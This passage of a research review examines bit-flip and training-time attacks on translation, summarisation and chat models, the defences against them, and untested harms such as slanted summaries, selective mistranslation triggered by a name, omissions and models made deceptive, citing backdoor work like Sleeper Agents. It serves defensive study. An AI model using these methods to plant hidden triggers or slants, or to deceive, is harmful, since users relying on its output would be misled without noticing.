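Suppose a flip changes a stored weight by −0.64. In the original layer, the result changes by −3.84 if the flip hits the outlier's weight and by only −0.13 if it hits the other one. In the rotated layer, the result changes by −2.81 or −2.62, depending on which weight the flip hits, so rotation reduces the worst error but makes the mildest one much larger.

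Spreading the outlier over more channels reduces the damage further. Across 512 channels, an input of 6 contributes 6/√512, or about 0.27, to each, and the same flip changes the result by about 0.17. Other channels also contribute to each value, so the change can be larger. Rotated Robustness mixes the strongest channels most widely and the others less, which saves time. The operator rotates the weights once, before converting them to INT8.

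The tests covered eight models, from OPT-125M to Qwen2.5-14B. Liu and Chen ran a new gradient-guided search against each protected model and allowed up to 100 flips.

| Model | Flips before perplexity exceeded 100, Rotated Robustness | Flips before perplexity exceeded 100, ordinary rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 79 | 40 |
| SmolLM2-360M | More than 100 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99 | 80 |
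| Llama-3.2-1B | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 | More than 100 | More than 100 |

The ordinary rotation comes from QuaRot, a method for compressing models. This rotation worked about as well on the five largest models, so a model that uses one may already have much of this protection.

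The tests also support the outlier explanation. Liu and Chen confirmed one flip in each of three unprotected models that was enough to ruin the model, and all three flips were in weights attached to the strongest 0.3% of channels in their layer. When they assigned channels to mixing levels at random, Llama-2-7B reached a perplexity of about 181,000 after 100 flips, compared with 5.31 when the strongest channels got the most mixing.

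Recreating those three faults in the protected models took 1,906 to 12,197 flips, but an attacker has no reason to recreate an old fault exactly. On OPT-125M, the new search passed the threshold after 79 flips, compared with the 1,906 needed to recreate the old fault.

The defence adds 0.097% to 0.584% to the model's storage. On an H200 card, it slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% and token generation by 0.5% to 9.8%.

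All these tests measure general degradation and cover only INT8 weights in the Transformer's linear layers. The paper excludes embeddings, normalisation weights and INT8 scales but doesn't specify whether the linear layers include the output head. The number of flips in the random-fault test suggests that it is not included. Llama-2-7B received an average of 15,542,041 flips per trial. With eight bits per weight and a 0.0003 chance of flipping each bit, this corresponds to 6.476 billion weights, the size of the Transformer blocks without the output head. Including the head's 131 million weights would have added about 315,000 flips.

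The tests therefore provide no evidence of protection against TFL's main attack, which changes only the output head. The same identity would apply to the head, which is also a matrix multiplication. In T5 and OPUS-MT, rotating the head would require the model to reverse the rotation at each embedding lookup or keep a second copy of the matrix. Even a rotated head might not stop TFL, because the attacker could compute gradients for the rotated weights and search again.

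The rotation is also unlikely to help models with floating-point weights, because flipping the top exponent bit can be disastrous even without an outlier.

### Finding and repairing damage

BitFlipScope locates altered bits after someone has noticed that a model is damaged. If a clean copy is available, the method runs both models on the same inputs and compares the vectors after each block of layers. The vectors match until the first damaged block. The method then narrows the search to a part of that block, then to a matrix, and finally to the altered bits. For one 16-block model, this took about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged matrix restored the original accuracy in every case.

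Without a clean copy, Karamat and colleagues change the strength of one block at a time. A block adds its result F(h) to the vector h, and they multiply that addition by a factor α:

new vector = h + α F(h).

Changing α slightly in a healthy block has little effect on the loss. In a damaged block, the loss rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. The repair sets α to zero, which removes the block.

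They tested this on two INT8 models, using single bit flips that AttentionBreaker's search had selected. The smaller Llama model's MMLU accuracy fell from 61.0% to 3.2% and recovered to 51.0%. The larger model's fell from 69.0% to 3.9% and recovered to 56.0%. The method found the damaged block in all eight single-flip tests, and also worked in two examples with two damaged blocks.

This approach works only if the damage shows up in the loss on the test questions. TFL tries to avoid such damage, and its flips in the output head are outside the blocks that BitFlipScope examines. NMT-Stroke would clearly raise the loss, but it may change many layers, and removing all of them would leave little of the model. Removing even one of OPUS-MT's six decoder layers would probably hurt more than removing one of about 30 in a Llama model.

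For small translation models, reloading the weights is easier than locating individual bit flips. A disk that delivers 3 GB per second can load the German–English OPUS-MT file in about 0.1 seconds. Locating the flips makes more sense for very large models, or when investigating how the fault occurred.

### Guarding the normalisation weights

Cai and colleagues propose protecting some weights more strictly than others. They say the most vulnerable bits are mostly in the normalisation weights, which typically make up less than 0.05% of a translation model. The size estimate is right, since a model with the original base Transformer's dimensions has 30,720 normalisation weights, about 0.03% of its 104 million weights. A processor could read all 30,720 in a few microseconds.

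Single flips in value, output-projection and feed-forward weights reduced translation quality at least as much as flips in normalisation weights, which doesn't match the paper's claim that normalisation weights are the most vulnerable. Those three groups are also far larger, so a random fault that ruins the model is much more likely to occur in them than in the normalisation weights.

If a defence protects only the normalisation weights, an attacker can also search for other weights to change. NMT-Stroke still succeeded when Rowhammer's limits pushed its search away from clusters of normalisation weights. This suggests that an attacker could get around the defence but does not prove it, because the restricted search could still use some normalisation weights. Nobody appears to have repeated the attack with all of them protected.

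SBFA is a closer comparison because its integer-only search excluded the normalisation weights and other small floating-point groups. Some tests needed a few more flips under this restriction, but the attack always succeeded, so protecting the small groups would make the attack harder but not stop it.

For TFL, the output head would be the first candidate for strict protection. Guo and colleagues limited the search to the last three quarters, half or quarter of the model. On Qwen3-8B, the attack took four flips in all three cases. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it took 22, 28 and 36 flips, compared with nine when the search covered the whole model and seven when it covered only the head. Protecting the early layers would therefore not have stopped the attack. All these searches included the head, so they do not show what would happen if only the head were protected.

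In INT8 models, the scales need protection too, because each one affects many weights. Liu and Chen cite Flip-S, an attack that changes scales instead of weights, and note that existing defences do not adequately cover it.

Protecting specific bits might be more effective than protecting specific groups of weights. The top exponent bit is 0 in nearly all OPUS-MT weights, so the program could keep a short list of exceptions and reset that bit to 0 in every other weight. This should prevent most single-flip collapses in a floating-point model with little overhead, but it is inferred from the number format and has not been tested. It would not stop NMT-Stroke, which never flips the top exponent bit.

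### Checking the translations

Output checks examine the text a model produces, so they work even when the operator cannot inspect its weights. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* uses a classifier to look for unusual features in the text, and its tests included hardware errors in T5 and OPUS-MT. Such a classifier can catch gibberish but may miss a sentence forced by NMT-Stroke, because that sentence is normal text.

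Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest further checks as future work, such as test questions with known answers and comparisons of numbers and dates. The evaluations above do not cover these checks on an attacked translation model, so the following is inference.

The simplest check for NMT-Stroke is to look for different source sentences with the same translation. Short phrases such as "Thank you" would cause false alarms, so the check should cover only longer sentences. This check would usually detect the attack by the second sentence. A test sentence with a known translation would also reveal it.

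Neither check would detect an attack that changes only a few selected inputs. The operator would have to examine every translation, for instance by translating it back into the source language with a separate model and comparing the result with the original. This should catch a translation unrelated to its source, but it might miss a small but important error, such as "closed" for "open", if the comparison relies on matching words. A program that compares meaning would be better, though it would also make mistakes. Back-translation could also roughly double the computation required.

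Checking that every number and name in the source appears in the translation takes relatively little computation. It could expose a changed price or dose, but it needs rules for legitimate differences such as "1,000" and "1.000". Comparing the lengths of the source and the translation should catch most endless output, but neither check would detect a missing "not".

### Defences and objectives

The table lists what each defence achieved against each objective. A dash means none of the evaluations discussed above tested that pair on a language model. Most dashes are for attacks that keep the output readable.

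| Defence | Random faults | Collapse from chosen flips | One sentence for every input | Chosen answer for selected inputs | Fluent errors | Endless output | Removal of safety restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECC and memory refresh | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Enclaves | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| RADAR | Failed in every trial | Delayed on several models; all eight collapsed within 100 flips | – | – | – | – | – |
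| NeuroPots | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| LM-Fix | Detected 91.1% to 99.8% of single flips with 200 test tokens | – | – | – | – | – | Detected every trial of two attacks |
| FT2 | 92.92% less silent corruption, calculation errors only | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ReaLM | Perplexity rose by 0.29 instead of 18.54, calculation errors only | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Forget and Rewire | No failures in four models | All eight models collapsed within 46 flips | – | – | – | – | – |
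| Rotated Robustness | No failures in four models | Six of eight models withstood 100 flips | – | – | – | – | – |
| BitFlipScope | – | Recovered 80% to 83% of lost accuracy without a clean copy | – | – | – | – | – |
| Strict protection of normalisation weights | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Output checks | CLED tested on T5 and OPUS-MT | – | – | – | – | – | – |

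## Harmful changes of behaviour that have not been tested

A translation service that returns gibberish, or the same sentence for every input, will not stay in use for long. A fault that leaves almost all the output correct could do more harm, because people would keep relying on the model. The table defines four changes of behaviour that such a fault could cause.

| Change | Example | Through training | Through bit flips |
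| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent slant in otherwise accurate text | Summaries flatter one company whenever an article mentions it | Shown in summarisers and translators | Shown in chat models, with some false statements |
| Selective mistranslation | A changed name or number, or a lost "not" | Shown for chosen words in translation and speech recognition | Not shown; the nearest result is a false name in an answer |
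| Omission of particular content | A safety warning missing from a translated leaflet | Partly shown, by cutting a translation short | Not shown |
| Lasting change in disposition | An assistant that becomes less honest on every subject | Shown for deception | Claimed for hostility, on weak evidence |

No published bit-flip attack appears to have caused slanted output or selective mistranslation in a model built to translate or summarise, and none appears to have targeted speech recognition.

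### A slant that standard scores miss

A news article has many acceptable summaries, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* that an attacker can train a model to prefer the ones that suit the attacker. An ordinary backdoor makes the model give a wrong output when a trigger appears. Their "meta-backdoor" is meant to keep the output a reasonable summary while making it meet a further condition, such as sounding positive. The trigger is a name, so the model slants its summary of any article that mentions that name, whoever wrote the article.

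They trained BART, a summariser with 140 million parameters, on BBC news together with a fixed sentiment classifier. The loss was

L = α L_task + (1 − α) L_slant + (1/c) × L_comp.

L_task rewards good summaries of ordinary articles, and L_slant rewards summaries that the classifier rates as positive when the trigger is present. One part of L_comp rewards good summaries of articles with the trigger, and the other pushes sentiment the opposite way for articles without it. The classifier received averaged word vectors instead of chosen words, as in CogBias, the bit-flip attack that makes a model favour one side of a topic.

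Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried 15 triggers, from "Twitter" to invented names. Average positivity on articles with the trigger rose from 0.41 to between 0.49 and 0.70. They also measured ROUGE-1, which scores how many single words a summary shares with a human-written one. The intact model scored 41.01 on articles with an inserted trigger. The seven triggers that raised positivity only to about 0.5 lowered the score by at most 0.25 points. The eight stronger triggers lowered it by 0.8 to 1.7 points, which is still a small loss.

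ROUGE scores also did not reflect errors that matter to readers. In one summary, Michelin had agreed to buy a business for an undisclosed sum, but adding the trigger changed the sum to £1.5 billion. In another case, the trigger changed a summary about the evacuation of 1,000 people from a flooded town into one about firefighters rescuing four farmers. The article does report that rescue, so the positive tone came from leaving out the larger event.

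*Spinning Language Models* (2021), a longer paper by the same pair, applied the method to other tasks and kinds of slant. The slant can also affect outputs for inputs without the trigger. On a collection of patents, the share of summaries rated positive rose from 83.6% to 91.7% with the trigger, but fell to 44.3% without it. Without the trigger, ROUGE-1 on those patents fell by only 0.7 points. On Newsroom, a large news collection, the attack barely worked, raising the share from 48.9% to 51.3%.

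The translation tests used German–English and Russian–English models. The German–English model has 74.4 million parameters, which fits the size of the OPUS-MT file and suggests it is the model Cai and colleagues attacked. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the translators largely kept their BLEU scores. In one example translation, the model trained for negative sentiment called an escaped lion "disgraced". Fewer than half of the German–English model's tokens also occurred in the sentiment classifier's vocabulary, and this mismatch harmed both the translation and the intended sentiment.

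### The same effect from 12 flips

Yan and colleagues' CogBias biased Llama-3.2-3B towards Coca-Cola over Pepsi by flipping 12 bits, without training. An answer counted as a success if its sentiment moved in the intended direction by more than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | Brands, no attack | Brands, CogBias | Climate change, no attack | Climate change, CogBias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
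| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8% | 84.6% | 10.3% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.4% | 71.8% | 9.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.3% | 62.8% | 9.0% | 59.0% |

The rates without an attack are above zero because the models choose words partly at random, so some answers shift by chance. In a separate comparison on Llama, 12 random flips succeeded on 19.3% of prompts and the 12 selected flips on 85.0%. For this narrow goal, fine-tuning on 300 biased examples, which adjusted about 2.3 million parameters, did only slightly better, at 89.6%.

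The side effects on Llama were also small. Perplexity rose by 0.06%, and sentiment towards 14 other brands changed by an average of 0.021. Yan and colleagues report these checks for one model and one pair of brands.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The 78 test prompts came from the same pool of 1,000 as the prompts that guided the search, although the two sets were separate. The classifier that guided the search apparently also judged the results, so the flips may partly exploit its mistakes. The paper describes its figures as averages over ten runs, but nearly all the success rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 78, as they would after a single run. The direction of the shift on climate change is also unclear. The set-up scores support for the scientific consensus as positive, and the results show a positive shift, but the text describes a shift towards scepticism.

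The altered text was also sometimes inaccurate. When asked which brand was more environmentally friendly, the intact model listed initiatives by both companies, while the attacked model generated the claim that Pepsi had adopted none. Yan and colleagues also mention false statements about market value. CogBias therefore shows a consistent slant, but the harder case, in which every individual statement remains true, has not been demonstrated.

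The meta-backdoors of 2021 changed the stance of summarisers and of GPT-2, a general language model. The CogBias paper does not cite them, and claims that no earlier backdoor in a language model aimed to change its stance. CogBias does appear to be the first attack to produce such a slant with bit flips.

### One wrong word

Someone who cannot read the source may not notice one wrong name or number in a translation. Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, trained translation models to make similarly small errors. They took sentence pairs containing "him" or "her", replaced the pronoun with the name "Brunson", and replaced the corresponding word in the translation with an insult. A model trained on these pairs learned to use the insult when a text mentioned Brunson.

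For English–German, they altered between 0.02% and 0.2% of 4.5 million training pairs, or about 900 to 9,000. With about 900 altered pairs, a Transformer trained from scratch produced the insult in 90.3% of altered test sentences and 88.3% of 1,000 real tweets that mentioned the name. BLEU on ordinary text fell by 0.02 points, far too little to notice.

An already trained model was harder to change. Altering the same 0.02% of pairs gave success rates of 31.3% on the test sentences and 17.3% on the tweets. With 0.2% altered, the rates rose to 76.5% and 84.7%. A bit-flip attacker also starts from a trained model, so these lower success rates may be the fairer comparison, although training and bit flips change the weights in very different ways.

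Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the insult appeared, so their results do not establish that the rest of the sentence was right. An insult would also stand out to most readers. They mention an earlier attack that made a German–English model translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee", and criticise it because the trigger and its replacement must have similar meanings. This requirement limits the attacker's choice of words, but it also makes the error much harder to spot.

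*GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise version of the attack for speech recognition. The trigger is a burst of noise, about 0.4 seconds long, which the attacker lays over a single spoken word. The speech has at least 158 times the power of the noise, so listeners should still hear the original word. The model transcribes a different word, such as "allowed" instead of "denied", without changing the rest of the sentence. During training, the attacker adds the noise to randomly chosen words and changes only those words in the transcripts, which avoids the telltale clusters of identical transcripts that earlier attacks produced.

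GhostWord succeeded in 89.3% of attempts on average across four models and two languages. Defences that try to remove the backdoor lowered this to 29.1% but raised the word error rate on normal speech from 21.5% to 45.0%. Nafez and colleagues argue that this trade-off is hard to avoid with a large vocabulary, because suppressing one word shifts probability to many others. The problem would be less serious after a bit-flip attack, since the operator could normally reload a clean copy of the weights.

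The bit-flip results closest to selective mistranslation are TFL, which inserted false keywords into answers to two questions, and Flip-Agent, which controlled the choice of vendor when a trigger word appeared. Neither attack had to preserve the meaning of a source text. A selective mistranslation would have to occur in many different sentences while leaving the surrounding words correct.

### Missing content

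An omission is hard to notice because the reader sees nothing suspicious. Chen and colleagues trained a crude form of this behaviour by using the end marker as the replacement word. In their example, the source is "I want to ask Brunson to reconsider his action", and the German output stops after "Ich möchte" ("I would like"). Earlier attacks on the input had also made translation systems drop everything after a certain phrase.

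These truncated outputs omit whatever text follows the break, and a sentence that stops after two words is easy to notice. Leaving out a chosen warning while translating the sentences around it requires more control, because the model would have to recognise the warning by its meaning, skip it, and continue at the right place.

Omissions are harder to notice in summaries, which leave out most of the source anyway. The flood example shows that a model trained only for positive sentiment can drop the main event without any instruction to omit it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not measure how often this happened. None of the bit-flip attacks discussed so far tries to remove particular content.

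### One hostile answer

A disposition is a tendency that shows up in many situations, including ones unlike those where someone first noticed it. A model is dishonest in this sense only if it misleads people more often than before, across different subjects and kinds of conversation, so an occasional lie is not enough.

In 2025, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* claimed that flipping one bit could create what it calls Artificial Bad Intelligence. According to its abstract, the altered model responded to ordinary queries with statements that humans should be exterminated. But the prompt behind this answer, printed in the appendix, already contains the hostile idea and asks the model to defend it: "Please explain why humanity ought to be exterminated."

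The intact model gave a muddled reply about the extinction of species and suggested that the user might mean science fiction, but it did not refuse the request. The altered model argued for the premise, partly on the grounds that humans were Earth's earliest life form. This change is real and harmful, but it shows a model agreeing with the premise of a loaded question. Similar statements in reply to neutral questions about cooking or travel would be evidence of hostility.

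The paper also reports that 91.2% of samples in this group contained harmful content, but its search kept a bit only if flipping it produced harmful output for at least one of 100 queries built around sensitive words such as "leak" and "privilege". Because the bits were chosen for producing harmful answers to these queries, the high rate is weak evidence of how the models behave on other subjects.

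Accuracy in the same group fell to 0.052, compared with 0.573 after random flips. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* describes this as comprehensive collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the bad behaviour is controllable and stealthy. It is also unclear how many flips the averages reflect, because each group reportedly "underwent 500-bit flip units". The printed answer is best read as a stray output from a badly damaged model, not as evidence that one bit gave the model a new disposition.

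Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which bit flips made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Removing refusals is closer to a change in disposition.

### Evidence on honesty

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Yan and colleagues include among earlier backdoors, trained models whose deceptive behaviour survived later safety training. No bit-flip attack appears to have tried to make a model dishonest.

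Editing the weights directly can also affect honesty, at least for the better. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that ordered it to deceive the user. When the user stated that neon is normally a gas, the original model replied that it was a liquid at room temperature, while the edited model confirmed the statement. The printed examples come from cases where the original model lied and the edited model was honest, so they do not show how often the effect occurs. They also concern resistance to an order to lie, which is different from lying without one.

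Corrupting a model's weights may be less likely to make an honest model deceptive than to make a deceptive model honest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) examined models' answers to scenarios that tempted them to recommend deception. Rewording the scenario, sampling another answer or disturbing the model's internal signals often turned a deceptive answer into an honest one, while honest answers mostly stayed honest. If bit flips in the weights have a similar effect, random flips should rarely make an honest model deceptive. An attacker could still find one of the rare flips that do by searching for them.

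### Whether a few flips could be enough

The training results give some reason to think that bit flips could cause these changes, because they show that a network can hold a slant or a chosen mistranslation while its standard scores barely change. They don't show that a few flips to the original model would be enough. Training can adjust every weight by whatever amount helps, and the BART experiments ran for 200,000 steps, whereas a bit-flip attacker changes a handful of weights by amounts set by the number format.

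The next premise is that a few weights have enough influence to produce the behaviour. CogBias supports this for a slant, and TFL for a short answer. Yan and colleagues also offer a proof that only a few bits are sensitive. Suppose that only r × s weights have any effect on the sentiment score's slope or curvature, and each weight has b bits. The number of sensitive bits is then at most

r × s × b.

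This is correct but nearly circular. In a trained network, almost every weight has some slope, even if tiny. An upper limit on the number of sensitive bits also doesn't prove that any exist, or that flipping them together would produce the slant an attacker wants.

Attackers tend to need more bit flips when they want more control over the output, as they did for longer sentences in NMT-Stroke and for unrelated answers in TFL. This matters more for attacks that cause omissions or affect honesty, where the right behaviour differs from one input to the next, than for attacks that change a single word, where the model writes the rest of the sentence anyway. CogBias also worked less well on larger models, but the three models tested came from different families, so size may not have been the cause.

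The argument also assumes that the attacker can measure the desired behaviour well enough to search for it. A classifier can rate sentiment, and a probability can show how close a model is to producing a chosen word, but honesty has no comparable score. Even a narrower trait such as sycophancy is difficult to measure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) examined how often 11 models changed an answer when a user pushed back. The models that gave way most when the user asserted the opposite answer were often not the ones that gave way most when the user only expressed doubt. A search that optimised one of these measures might leave the other unchanged.

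The change must then stay confined to its target, which is the weakest part of the argument for most of the four behaviours. A single TFL flip apparently lowered Qwen3-8B's general knowledge score, and in the patent experiment, the sentiment of texts without the trigger shifted even when training included a compensating loss. CogBias confined its changes much better, but only with an explicit penalty for changing other outputs. Without that penalty, its measure of general ability fell to 16% of the full attack's value.

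Finally, the attack must use bits that can be flipped in real memory. Wang and colleagues say that flipping bits in hardware takes much time and effort, and Yan and colleagues did not test CogBias on physical memory. If any of its 12 bits fell on cells that cannot flip in the required direction, the attacker would need substitute bits that produce the same slant. Unwanted flips are also a bigger problem here than in an attack meant to make the model collapse, where further damage helps the attacker.

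Flipping a few bits could therefore plausibly slant a chat model's output, but this has not been proven in real memory. The case that an attack could cause selective mistranslation is reasonable but indirect. The argument that an attack could make a model omit chosen content or become less honest in general rests mostly on the fact that networks can learn many things.

### What a sound simulated test would report

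Researchers can study these risks on an isolated copy of a model, without using vulnerable hardware. Each of the four changes needs its own measure of success and its own check for side effects.

| Change | What to measure on new inputs | What should stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slant | Ratings from readers and from a classifier that did not guide the search | Factual accuracy, and sentiment towards similar names |
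| Selective mistranslation | Share of targeted words that change while the rest of the sentence stays correct | Other names, numbers and negations |
| Omission | Share of targeted statements missing from the output | Share of other statements kept |
| Disposition | Several kinds of task and subject, compared with the intact model | Knowledge of the relevant facts |

The new inputs should differ from those in the search by more than a few words. Tests for a slant could include documents by other writers, longer texts and names the model has to recognise from context. Tests for a disposition should include subjects absent from the search. A test of honesty also has to establish what the model knows, because a damaged model that has forgotten whether neon is a gas may answer wrongly without any tendency to deceive. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* records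 whether the model believes the statement in each honesty item, which helps to distinguish deception from lost knowledge.

Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with and without the user's challenge as a matched control, which lets them subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. They also separate cases where the model corrects a mistake from cases where it abandons a right answer, which a single rate would combine. A bit-flip test could run the same pairs of conversations on the intact and altered models.

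Overall quality scores are needed, but they are not enough to detect harmful changes. Chen and colleagues' translator lost only 0.02 BLEU, yet it inserted an insult into about nine in ten of the sentences that mentioned one particular name. A test should therefore report quality separately for sentences close to the target and for ordinary text.

The baseline should consist of many sets of random flips that match the selected set in number of bits, bit positions and layer types. A baseline that mostly hits low-order bits would make almost any attack look precise. In the CogBias comparison, random flips raised the success rate on Llama from 12.5% to 19.3%, so selecting the bits accounts for about 66 of the reported 85 points. One random set could be unusually harmless or harmful, so the spread matters as well as the average.

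Detection rates should cover checks of both the weights and the output. Yan and colleagues report that CogBias barely changed the statistical distribution of the weights, but a checksum would still detect the change. Rare changes are harder to detect by checking the output. If a change affects one sentence in 1,000, an inspector who checks 300 random sentences has a 74% chance of seeing no affected sentences. The inspector would need to check about 3,000 sentences for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise the error.

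Targeted checks can be more efficient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose inserting candidate names into the same text and comparing the outputs. This can expose a slant even if the defender does not know its direction, but the defender must first guess which names to try. A useful report would give the share of altered models that this method catches and the share of intact models it wrongly flags, including results for names missing from the defender's list.
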